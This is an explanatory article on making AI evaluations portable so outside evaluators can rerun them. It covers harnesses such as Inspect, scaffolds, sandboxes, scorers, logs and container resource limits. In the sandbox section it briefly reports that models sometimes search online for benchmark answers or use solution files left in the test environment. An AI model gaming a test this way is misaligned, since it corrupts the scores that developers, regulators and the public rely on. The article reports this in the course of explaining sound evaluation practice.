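# Running the same AI evaluation elsewhere: portable evaluation software and outside scrutiny

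## What must move for a test to be repeated elsewhere

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks for an AI model, with rules for scoring its answers or actions. Companies that develop models run evaluations before and after release, and publish the scores as evidence of what a model can do and how dangerous it might be. Anyone outside the company who doubts a score has to repeat the evaluation. A third-party evaluator is a government institute, auditor or researcher who tests a model without having developed it. A rerun is a third-party evaluator's repeat of a reported evaluation, with the same tasks and the same stated settings. Portability is the extent to which an evaluation still runs and measures the same thing at another institution or on another machine.

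*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists independent verification of companies' capability and safety claims as the first benefit of outside testing. This takes more than a copy of the questions. A published score rests on the task data, the evaluation framework, the scaffold, the sandbox, the served model, the scorer and the log, and a difference in any of the first six can change the score.

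### From the task to the score

UK AISI extensively uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to find a flag, usually a short string of text, hidden in a target computer system. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 60% of 200 such challenges, and an institute in another country wants to repeat the test.

The institute first needs the task data, meaning the instructions to the model, the files on the target system and the correct flags. It also needs to know the benchmark's version, because benchmarks change as their makers fix errors. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a 2026 guide from an association of government testing bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends version numbers that distinguish significant design changes from bug fixes. The institute must also know which tasks the score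 covers, because two evaluators can honestly report scores on the same benchmark that are based on different questions. As a rule of thumb, the Network advises evaluators to adjust their prompts on 70–80% of the items and report results only on the remaining 20–30%.

The evaluation framework, also called a harness, is the software that sends tasks to the model, runs its tools, scores the results and keeps the records. Small decisions in it can change the scores. For example, if one site's framework retries a request after a network failure and the other's records a wrong answer, the scores will differ even though the model behaved identically.

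A language model only produces text, so to attack a target system it needs a scaffold, a program that lets it use tools and take many steps as an agent. UK AISI describes the scaffold in its agent tests as a set of tools, a prompting procedure and error handling. A second site that uses different tools is testing a different agent. The budget of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) must also match, since UK AISI has found higher success rates on cyber tasks when it allowed larger budgets.

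The agent acts inside a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine that keeps it from affecting other systems. Sandboxes make a test easier to move because the target system can be copied as a package, but their settings must be copied too. Models sometimes search for benchmark answers online or find solution files left in the test environment. If the developer turned internet access off and an institute leaves it on, the institute may be measuring how well the model searches.

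Repeating a test also requires the same served model, meaning the model as loaded on hardware to answer requests. An operator may store the model's parameters in a shorter number format to save memory (quantisation), or limit how much text the model can take in at once. According to the Network, different providers may serve the same underlying model "with materially different capabilities". Results also depend on the evaluator's own settings, such as how much the model reasons before it answers and whether the developer's safeguards are active. With safeguards active, some failures will be refusals. Even if the evaluator sets the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero, some variation remains, for instance from the way a provider processes requests in batches.

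The scorer is simple when the answer is a captured flag, because it only has to check whether the string matches. Open-ended answers are harder to score, and the scorer is often a second language model with a written marking guide. The second site then needs the same judge as well as the same candidate. The result also depends on how the scorer combines several attempts. Suppose the model always solves 100 of the 200 challenges, never solves 60, and solves the other 40 in half of its attempts. Its average is 60%. Many evaluators instead report pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. With five attempts, each of the 40 uncertain challenges has a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, of counting as solved, so the same model scores 69%.

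The evaluation log is the full record of the run: inputs, outputs, tool calls, scores, settings and software versions. It doesn't affect the score, but without it the second site can only guess at what the first one did. The Network wants evaluators to keep the judge's logs as well as the candidate's, and to record the model version, the provider and the exact state of the code.

### Three standards of sameness

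People who say that an evaluation "reproduces" may mean any of three things. The weakest is that a second site can run the code and get a score for every task without repairs by the original team. This is useful and far from guaranteed, but a run can finish without errors and still produce wrong scores. A common cause is a mistake in the chat template, the format that marks where the user's text ends and the model's begins. With the wrong template, a model may answer badly without any error message appearing.

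A stricter standard requires that |s₁ − s₂| ≤ t, where s₁ and s₂ are the two sites' scores and t is a tolerance the parties fix before they see the results. The tolerance cannot be zero. In the example above, the 40 uncertain challenges make the number of solved tasks vary from run to run with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.2 tasks. The standard deviation of the difference between two runs is about 4.5 tasks. So even if nothing changes between the sites, about one pair of scores in twenty will differ by more than 4.4 percentage points. With a tolerance of one percentage point, more than half of all perfect reruns would fail.

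The third standard is that both sites reach the same conclusion. UK AISI's long-term aim is to tie its tests to capability thresholds, levels of ability that should trigger some action, and to define in advance which results count as above them. If the threshold is 50%, scores of 60% and 68% fail a tolerance of four points, but both sites conclude that the model has crossed the threshold. Scores of 60% and 62% are within tolerance, but lead to conflicting conclusions if the threshold is 61%. Neither standard implies the other, so a report of a successful rerun means little unless readers know which standard the evaluator applied.

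The appropriate standard depends on the claim. The Network holds that scoring should always be the same across the runs an evaluator compares, but it allows more variation in how the model produces its answers. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and the second model's score is then poor evidence of what it could do with a better prompt. If a developer claims that its model *cannot* do something dangerous, an outside evaluator has good reason to depart from the developer's prompts and try harder to get the model to do it. If the developer's effort was weak, the scores should differ, and what matters is whether the developer's conclusion still holds. UK AISI advises against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone, and this applies to both sites.

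### Who does the testing

Developers do most AI evaluation, on their own models. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* that internal auditors get better access and more cooperation than external ones, but internal audits can also produce false assurance, or "audit washing". That risk is an argument for external audits by regulators, researchers, journalists and civil society groups.

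Britain was early among governments in building a testing team, which UK AISI has been doing since November 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. It does not certify models as safe because it considers the science too young for that. Singapore also has an AI Safety Institute, which has written about how to test whole AI systems rather than models alone, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation offers an evaluation framework called Moonshot.

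The American institute has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST, the Commerce Secretary re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name on most of its published evaluations. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that a September 2026 executive order made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. The centre's web page now gives its name as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its task is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It also assesses foreign models, including the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

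Observers disagree about how independent the American centre is and how much outsiders will learn from it. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* lists agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and denies that the resulting evaluations are independent of industry influence. When the last three joined, The Next Web reported that companies could leave the agreements at any time and that no statute required testing before release. In June 2026 Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre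 had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The stop was not total, since NIST's list of updates includes an item on GLM-5.3, a model released in August. Still, a rerun whose result stays inside government does not help outside readers decide whether to believe a developer.

OpenAI and Anthropic give pre-release access to METR, a private nonprofit research organisation that evaluates AI models, but most academics have no such arrangement. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that even evaluators invited by companies often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a standard of "appropriate" access, but there is no definition of what that means in practice.

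### Three ways to reach a model

Calling the developer's interface is the easiest method. The evaluator sends each task to servers run by the developer or a cloud company and gets the model's output back. This requires no special hardware and works even when the developer keeps the model's parameters secret. But the evaluator has to trust the company running the servers. That company can change its configuration between two runs, and every question passes through its machines.

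With an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the evaluator can host the model instead. The questions then stay with the evaluator, who can also keep the model and its software unchanged throughout the test. But a faulty set-up can make the model perform worse. The Network regards this as a particular risk of self-hosting, and advises evaluators to compare early results on a small set of tasks with the developer's published scores and to investigate large gaps. This advice is sensible, but it creates a problem when the developer's score is in doubt, because an institute that keeps adjusting its set-up until the scores match is no longer testing that score. It would do better to calibrate on one benchmark and test the disputed claim on another.

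Some tests fit neither route because developers want to protect their models and evaluators want to protect their unpublished questions, which lose their value once a model has trained on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the problem of mutual privacy. One answer is to bring the model and the questions together inside a closed site that exposes neither.

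### From one-off scripts to shared frameworks

For a long time each team wrote its own test code. A benchmark came with a script written for the models its developers were using, and other laboratories rewrote the script for theirs. The same habit appears in AI auditing more broadly, which includes tests of hiring tools and facial recognition. Ojewale and colleagues catalogued 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 practitioners, who often adapted existing tools or built new ones from scratch. The paper also cites an earlier survey of 152 auditors, in which 62% used existing tools but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit.

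Shared frameworks for language models were developed in response to this. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, published its Language Model Evaluation Harness, and Stanford University followed with HELM. Both ran many benchmarks on many models through common code. On 10 May 2024 the British institute released Inspect, the framework it uses to write its own tests, under an open-source licence. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) described it as the first safety-testing platform from a state-backed body to be made available for wider use. Inspect also supports agents, so one package can handle the questions, the scaffold and the scoring.

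Six months later, on 21 November 2024, bodies from nine countries (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia) and the European Union met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) refers to a new phase of cooperation on AI safety. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the same ten members dropped "safety" from the name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

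According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network completed its first guide to good practice around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guide is for third-party evaluators who run existing, automatically scored tests. It recommends shared frameworks such as Inspect and Moonshot because they make results easier to replicate and reduce the errors that evaluators introduce themselves. Tests of agents are formally outside its scope, although many of its practices apply to them. Scaffolds and sandboxes raise further problems of method, and the members plan to give agents particular attention in later guidance.

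## Writing an evaluation and its records so that others can run it

*Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, divides a test into parts that a second site can replace one at a time. Its documentation describes three main components: a dataset, a solver and a scorer. An author combines them in a short Python file called a task. The file doesn't have to name the model under test, because whoever runs the task chooses the model. One institute can therefore run another's task file on a model that the author never had access to.

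The dataset is usually a table with two columns, "input" for the prompts and "target" for the right answers or grading guidance. The solver covers everything between the question and the final answer. The simplest solver, `generate`, sends the prompt to the model and collects the reply. Authors can also chain solvers, for example to have the model reason step by step, answer, and then criticise and revise its answer. A complete agent scaffold also counts as a solver. The scorer grades the final output by matching text, by asking another model, or by a rule the author writes.

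Each company's interface expects requests in its own format, so Inspect has a provider layer between the solver and the model that translates them. Inspect supports the major developers' interfaces, cloud platforms such as AWS Bedrock, and models that evaluators host themselves with inference software such as vLLM. An institute with an unusual interface can write an extension for it without changing the task. Inspect also logs every run, and evaluators can use a viewer to read individual samples as well as the overall result.

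### A small evaluation, moved twice

Suppose an institute wants to know how well models convert units. It writes 200 questions in a file called `questions.jsonl`, one to a line:

```
{"input": "A tank holds 3 cubic metres. How many litres is that?", "target": "3000"}
```

The rest of the evaluation fits in a file called `units.py`:

```python
from inspect_ai import Task, task
from inspect_ai.dataset import json_dataset
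from inspect_ai.scorer import includes
from inspect_ai.solver import generate

@task
def unit_questions():
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("questions.jsonl"),
        solver=generate(),
        scorer=includes(),
    )
```

The command `inspect eval units.py --model openai/MODEL-NAME` runs the evaluation in `units.py` on an OpenAI model. To test another company's model, the evaluator changes the text after `--model`, installs that company's Python package and supplies an access key. The questions, the solver and the scorer stay the same.

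Other things change even when nobody edits the file. The task sets no temperature or maximum answer length, so each provider's defaults apply. Two of the model names in Inspect's examples end in "latest", so the provider decides which version answers. This is fine for a tutorial, but a rerun six months later may test a different model under the same name.

The `includes` scorer has a flaw that may only show when the model changes. It marks an answer as correct if the target string appears anywhere in it. It therefore passes "3000 litres" but also the wrong answer "13000 litres", and it fails the correct answer "3,000 litres" because of the comma. If one model puts commas in large numbers and another doesn't, the difference in punctuation will look like a difference in ability. The author could switch to a scorer that compares numbers, or have a second model judge the answers. A task that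 uses a judge model should name it explicitly, since a judge left to a default setting may change along with the tested model.

Now suppose a second institute downloads an open-weight model and runs the task on its own machine. The command becomes `inspect eval units.py --model hf/ORGANISATION/MODEL-NAME`, where `hf` stands for the Hugging Face model library. The institute is now responsible for the chat template, the number format and the limit on input length. It also needs the same 200 questions, so a task that downloads its data from a public site should specify an exact version of the file. Inspect can cache a model's outputs and reuse them to save money, but two runs that share cached outputs will match exactly, so comparing them can't show how much the model's answers vary.

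If the two institutes test the same model and get different results, the separation between solver and scorer helps them find out why. The second institute can run its scorer on the answers in the first one's log, without calling the model again. If the resulting score matches the first institute's, the difference arose while the model was producing its answers. Otherwise, the two institutes are grading differently.

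### Choosing a framework

Inspect standardises the structure of a test and leaves its content to the author. The other well-known frameworks fix more of the content, which saves work if that content suits the evaluator's purpose.

| Framework | What it standardises | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | The parts of a task, the provider layer, agent tools and the log | New tests, tests of agents, and tests that must run on many providers |
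| EleutherAI's harness | Prompts and scoring rules for a large library of academic benchmarks | Comparing open-weight models on published benchmarks |
| HELM | A selection of benchmarks and a common way of running them on every model | Public leaderboards, and checking the scores on them |
| Moonshot | Ready-made sets of tests, with tools for adversarial testing alongside | Teams that want to test a model or finished application with little programming |

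The selection of tasks is a large part of what HELM offers. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025), a leaderboard for long inputs, uses five tasks from existing benchmarks, including two of the 13 in RULER. Readers can compare its scores with each other, but not with a developer's score on all of RULER. Moonshot and Inspect overlap more, since both come with many public benchmarks, and three governments have compared the two in a joint exercise.

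Even when two frameworks run a benchmark of the same name, their scores may not be comparable. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's LLaMA 65B model scored 63.7 in one framework and 48.8 in another on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. One framework took the answer letter the model preferred as its choice, and the other took the full answer text the model considered most probable. Both methods are defensible, but the 15-point gap is larger than many differences between models.

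Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, has a similar problem. It equals exp(L/N), where L is the model's total loss on the text and N is the text's length, which some scripts count in tokens and others in words. For Meta's Llama-2-7B, Batzner and colleagues report a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, from the same L. Researchers often use perplexity to check whether compression has damaged a model. Someone who compared 5.47 per token for the original with 8.79 per word for the compressed version would conclude that the damage was severe, even if there was none.

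An institute that wants to check a developer's score should therefore start with the same version of the framework that the developer used. It can then translate the test into its own framework, and if the score changes, it should suspect the translation first.

### One prompt for every model

Fixing the prompt and scaffold makes runs easier to repeat, but it can understate what some models can do. Suppose model A solves 70% of a set of tasks with any reasonable prompt, while model B solves 55% with the standard prompt and 72% with a prompt written for it. A leads by 15 points when both models get the standard prompt, but B leads by 2 points when each gets its best prompt.

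Changing the scaffold can have opposite effects even on closely related models. Batzner and colleagues looked at published results on CORE-Bench Hard, an agent benchmark, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, each run in two scaffolds, CORE-Agent and Claude Code. Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code substantially raised one version's accuracy and lowered the other's. Either scaffold, if chosen as the standard, would have understated what one of the versions could do. On CocoaBench, another agent benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached the same accuracy in two scaffolds, but one was cheaper and faster, so a tight budget could have made their scores differ.

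Letting every evaluator write its own prompts can skew comparisons, because the model that gets more tuning will tend to score higher. If an evaluator tries thirty prompts on one model and three on another, the difference in scores partly reflects the extra tuning. Tuning can also fit the prompt to the particular questions in the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science regards tuning on the data used for the final score as one of the most common and serious mistakes in this work. It recommends three sets of questions with no overlap: two to five items for a first look at the model's behaviour, a larger set for tuning, and a set that the evaluator doesn't read until tuning is over.

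If there is enough money, the evaluator can run the test twice. The first run uses the original solver, so its results can be compared directly with the published score. The second uses a solver tuned to each model, with the same number of attempts for every model. In Inspect, running both only requires two solvers, since the dataset and scorer don't change. If there is only enough money for one run, the original solver is the better choice for checking a disputed published score, and the tuned one is better for testing a claim that a model lacks some dangerous ability.

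### Faults in the frameworks

Two sites that use the same framework can agree on a wrong score, because they share its bugs. In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the problems that users report with 57 evaluation harnesses for language models, computer vision and other kinds of machine learning. They collected 19,638 issues, the bug reports and requests that users file on GitHub, and kept the 16,560 about running evaluations. Two of the researchers classified a sample of 377 issues by hand. A language model then classified the rest, after matching the researchers' final labels for the cause in 89% of cases. The two researchers had at first agreed in only 78% of cases, so the results are approximate.

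Missing features accounted for 24.3% of the issues, poor documentation for 20.3% and missing checks on data for 17.2%. Only 8.3%, or about 1,370 issues, concerned code that ran normally and produced wrong results. That share probably understates how common such errors are, because users notice a crash or a missing feature at once, but nobody reports a plausible wrong score until someone checks it against something else.

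One such error was in Hugging Face's Evaluate library, in a function that measures how well a model marks objects in images. The function should have divided the number of correctly marked pixels by the total number of correctly marked, wrongly marked and missed pixels, but it left the wrongly marked ones out of the total. A model that marked all 100 pixels of an object, and another 100 pixels of background, would have scored 1.0 instead of 0.5. In EleutherAI's harness, a bug gave a Llama model nearly perfect scores on a whole group of summarisation tasks. A user noticed the problem by comparing the scores with published results. The same harness gave Llama-2-7B a score of 0.615 on the question-answering benchmark TriviaQA with one inference program and 0.070 with another, because the two programs handled text differently.

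Installation problems are easier to notice, but they can stop a rerun before it starts. Unsuitable environments and changes in outside software caused 36% of the issues at the installation stage. Only 12 of the 57 harnesses offer a container image, which packages the software with what it depends on. With the others, a second site has to rebuild the environment itself. Only 13 can calculate the uncertainty of a score, so users of the rest have to work out whether a difference between two sites' scores could be due to chance.

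Zhao and colleagues recommend that developers of harnesses run independent implementations of each metric on the same outputs, and check each metric against rules that any correct one must obey, such as that a perfect answer must never lower a similarity score. The author of an evaluation can add a simpler safeguard by including a few sample answers with their correct scores. For the unit test, these might be "3000 litres", "3,000 litres" and "13000 litres". A second site can run the scorer on these samples before paying to run the model.

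### Working rules

The Network's July 2026 guide recommends that authors build evaluations from separate, interchangeable modules and give each version a three-part number. In the unit test, replacing text matching with a judge would turn version 1.0.0 into 2.0.0, because it alters the design. Adding fifty questions to version 1.0.0 would make it 1.1.0, and fixing the comma bug would make it 1.0.1. The number reflects the kind of change, not its effect on scores, so the comma fix might move a model's score by ten points while the extra questions might barely change it. After any fix to the scorer, the evaluator should rescore the old logs before comparing results.

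Each log should come with the model version, the provider, the commit hash (a code that identifies the exact state of the software), the prompt templates, and the inference and scoring settings. The Network also wants evaluators to label each log as a debugging, development or final run. Without labels, an outsider who receives forty logs can't tell whether the reported score came from the planned final run or from the best of forty attempts.

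Evaluators should start with small runs on part of the data, check that the logs are complete and the scores plausible, and then alternate between small debugging runs and larger ones before the full run. The larger runs are needed because small ones often miss rare faults. If a fault affects 5% of the questions, a run of ten questions has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of including at least one affected question, while a run of 60 has about a 95% chance. The evaluator also has to read the transcripts, because an average score doesn't distinguish an unintended refusal from a wrong answer. The Network leaves open which of its practices an evaluator with little money should put first.

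Much of this builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it on 30 January 2026 as an initial public draft, with comments open until 31 March. It has three parts, on choosing benchmarks, running evaluations and reporting results. The Network took three design principles from it: comparable results, realistic test conditions and control of costs. In July the Network's guide still cited the draft rather than a final version, so anyone who claims to follow 800-2 should say which text they mean. The practices are voluntary. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened comments on another draft, SP 2400-801. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", and uplift is the extent to which a system improves people's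 ability to do something.)

Full logs are also useful if an agent does something it shouldn't during a test. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) includes collecting, keeping and analysing evidence among ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate agents.

### Records that other frameworks can read

Inspect, HELM and EleutherAI's harness produce logs in different formats, and many scores appear only in a paper or on a website. Batzner and colleagues describe Every Eval Ever, a common format and public database for all these results. Each record shows who ran the evaluation, which model they tested, how they accessed it, what settings they used, and how to interpret the score. An optional second file holds the individual prompts, outputs and scores. Converters automatically translate logs from the three frameworks into the common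 format.

The project accepts incomplete records because a strict standard would exclude most existing results. It also keeps conflicting records, so the database can hold both MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B and show where each came from. By May 2026 it covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from 31 reporting formats. In 98% of the results, the platform that served the model was missing or marked as unknown.

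To see whether such records help with reruns, the team repeated fourteen HELM benchmarks on three models and compared the scores question by question with HELM's published ones. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that the results mostly matched. The exceptions had several causes:

- On a benchmark called Entity-Matching there was nothing to compare. The rows of the source data had changed order, so the same recipe selected different questions.
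- On a reasoning benchmark, HELM's published answers from the Pythia model were empty and had scored zero. The new run produced real answers, with low scores above zero. The fault was in the published result, and a developer or evaluator who matched it exactly would have reproduced an error.
- On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the individual scores agreed. The team attributes the rest to random variation in the model's answers.

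The WikiFact result shows why records of individual questions are worth keeping. If 8% of the scores differ, and half of the changes are increases and half are decreases, the two averages are identical, and someone who saw only the averages would conclude that nothing had changed. Even with these records, some smaller disagreements remained unexplained. When nobody has recorded how a model was served, a common format can reveal a discrepancy but not its cause.

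*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer for readers, a card that combines the test results with information about the benchmark and the model. The card shows whether there is enough information to repeat the test, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, whether the developer or someone else reported the score, and whether different reports of the score agree and used the same settings. Researchers see the missing settings listed by name, while policymakers can read a summary in plain words, for instance that nobody documented how the testers prompted the model.

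The team applied the cards to about 102,000 results. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one item on a short list of settings needed for a rerun. For ordinary benchmarks, the list contains only the temperature and the maximum answer length. It doesn't cover hardware or random seeds, so even a complete record might not be enough. Records for agent benchmarks always lacked the required information about the evaluation plan and its limits. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

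These figures probably overstate how much developers leave out. The test results come from Every Eval Ever, which takes many of its scores from leaderboards and papers. A setting that a developer published elsewhere may be missing from the database, but an outsider who wants to rerun the test would still have to search for it.

Also, 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 groups of scores, and the scores within 94 of those groups differed by more than 5%. That threshold doesn't account for chance, which can produce gaps of this size on a small benchmark, so some of the 94 are not real disagreements.

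### Who uses Inspect, and what it needs around it

Several evaluators have moved to Inspect instead of maintaining their own code. According to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, abandoned its internal framework for Inspect after a three-month trial. It said that Inspect had features, including secure sandboxes for agents, that would have taken months to build. METR has built an open-source cloud platform on top of Inspect for larger evaluations, and contributes to Inspect's code. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, and a companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains over 200 ready-made evaluations.

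These examples are good evidence that professional evaluators find Inspect useful, although the institute chose them itself. They are weaker evidence of portability. Apollo builds its new evaluations on Inspect, but we can't tell from that how hard it would be to move its old ones, and two organisations can use the same framework without comparing scores. Widespread use also makes more evaluators dependent on one framework.

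A task file is a small part of what a new testing team needs. The Engineering Playbook, which the institute released in June 2026, describes the rest of its system in five layers:

- Evaluate is the testing framework, Inspect.
- Isolate contains the code that agents run, with stronger containment for riskier work.
- Connect sits between researchers and model providers, so that the organisation can audit requests and control spending.
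- Run gives researchers their machines, data and computing power.
- Scale hosts the largest open-weight models on supercomputers.

The institute spent two years building this system, and says that most serious evaluation teams have had to develop similar infrastructure from scratch. A team can adopt one layer without the others. The unit-conversion test needs only Inspect and an access key. A test in which an agent attacks a computer system also needs the Isolate layer, and an institute needs Scale to host a very large model itself. The Playbook links to open-source code only where it exists, so a second site may have to build some parts from a description.

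## Packaging the environment in which an agent is tested

The unit-conversion test needs little computing power on the evaluator's machine, because the model only returns a line of text. An agent repairing a program needs much more, because it installs packages, compiles code and runs test suites in the sandbox. Any of these steps can fail if the machine runs out of memory or time. The log then records a failure, although the same agent might have solved the task on a more powerful machine.

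In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how uneven this load is. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 144 times on software tasks, using one of two models, and recorded memory use every second. The agent program needed about 185 MB, but memory use jumped for a second or two when it ran tests or installed packages. In the most extreme run, memory use averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB, so a limit of ten times the average would still have stopped the run. In most runs the agent repeated the same tests several times, and memory from earlier attempts sometimes stayed occupied, so a limit high enough for the first attempt could be too low for a later one. Three runs of one task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced different solutions, so the load is also hard to predict.

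### What a container image fixes and what it leaves open

A container image packages a task's files with the programs and libraries of an operating system. Software such as Docker starts a container from the image, and the agent inside sees only those files. Two sites with the same image have the same compiler, Python version and task files. They can confirm this by comparing the images' digests, which are checksums that change if any file changes.

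Sending the finished image is better than sending the recipe for building it, usually a text file called a Dockerfile. Most recipes download packages during the build, so two sites that use the same recipe months apart may get different versions. Finished images are large, though. Those for Zheng and colleagues' tasks were 2.9 to 17.3 GB each.

Much of the test environment can differ even when the image is identical. The container uses the host machine's memory, processor and kernel (the core of the operating system, which manages the hardware). The image also doesn't contain the outside servers from which the agent or the scoring script downloads packages during the test.

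In its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), Poolside, which develops coding models, lists the repairs it made to the agent benchmarks it ran. One of these benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, has 89 command-line tasks, each with its own environment, human-written solution and tests (*Terminal-Bench*, 2026). Poolside ran so many sandboxes at once that it hit the download limits of outside package servers, so it kept its own copies of the packages for seven tasks. It repaired nine other tasks because packages they depend on had changed since the tasks were built. On another benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, one task failed every time and would have failed even with a correct solution, because the kernel in Poolside's sandbox reported a dropped connection differently from what the test expected.

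### Anthropic's experiment with resource limits

Container software has two settings for memory. The reservation is the amount a container is guaranteed, and the limit is the amount at which the software kills the container. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and a number of processor cores for each task but does not specify how evaluators should enforce them.

Anthropic guaranteed each container the recommended resources and also capped it at that amount. Its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The leaderboard used a different sandbox provider, which let containers briefly exceed their allocation.

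In February 2026 Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported an experiment on this difference. The engineers ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1×) to no cap at all. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same. The post gives figures for three of the settings:

| Setting | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1× |
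|---|---|---|
| 1× | 5.8% | – |
| 3× | 2.1% | Up to 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Between 1× and 3×, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes. The error rate fell by 3.7 points, but the success rate barely changed because most of the agents that crashed were not on the way to a correct solution. Above 3×, the error rate fell by another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. The drop in errors would explain less than half of that gain even if every run that no longer crashed had succeeded. The rest came from agents solving tasks in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out.

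For example, one task involves fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some AI models begin by installing the standard Python packages for data science. This works with plenty of memory, but under tight limits the container runs out during the installation, before the agent has started writing its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in library, which takes much less memory. The memory limit therefore affects both how high the scores are and which model looks better.

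The effect went in the same direction for other Anthropic models but varied in size. Anthropic hasn't tested other companies' models rigorously. On SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software, the engineers ran 227 problems ten times each, and five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. The turning point at 3× therefore applies to Terminal-Bench 2.0 and would have to be measured separately for other benchmarks.

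Anthropic recommends that benchmark authors publish a reservation and a separate, higher limit for every task, chosen so that scores at the two differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount meets this condition. Anthropic also advises readers to doubt leads of less than 3 points on agent benchmarks until they know the set-ups matched.

Larger leads can be doubtful too. Poolside gave every Terminal-Bench 2.0 task 32 processor cores, 48 GB of memory and three hours. Its model Laguna XS.2 scored 35.7%, which Poolside compared with Claude Haiku 4.5's 29.8% from the official leaderboard. The gap of 5.9 points is about as large as the one Anthropic produced by changing resources alone. The leaderboard's limits were looser than 1×, so resources probably don't explain the whole gap, but the comparison is weak evidence that Laguna XS.2 is the better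 agent. Poolside warns that sandbox resources can change results drastically.

An outside evaluator who reruns the test faces the same problem. If the developer had no cap and the evaluator enforces 1×, the evaluator's score may be 6 points lower even though neither made a mistake. Counting the killed containers won't show how much of the gap the cap caused, since many of those runs would have failed anyway. To find out, the evaluator has to repeat at least part of the test with the developer's resource settings.

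### How Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its limits

Terminal-Bench 3.0 came out in July 2026 with 74 new tasks. According to Snorkel AI, which contributed to the benchmark, testing showed that agents were failing some tasks because the resource limits were too low. In August the Terminal-Bench team released version 4.0, with limits set by Anthropic's method. The team ran the tasks with ample time, memory and processing power, then chose limits that didn't affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit. The team also repaired 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because of unresolved problems with quality or platform compatibility.

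Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's post, ran the calibration experiments. An Anthropic employee therefore helped set the conditions of a benchmark that ranks Anthropic's models. The team keeps the data behind its announcement on a public site, so outsiders can check the choice of conditions.

With limits this generous, the benchmark measures what agents can do when resources are plentiful, and an agent gains little from finding an efficient method. The limits may also need recalibrating as agents change. Most frontier models rarely or never ran out of time, but Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the whole benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. A companion series, Terminal-Bench Challenges, sets no limits on processor, memory or time (Terminal-Bench, 2026), so a result there partly reflects how much computing power the entrant could afford.

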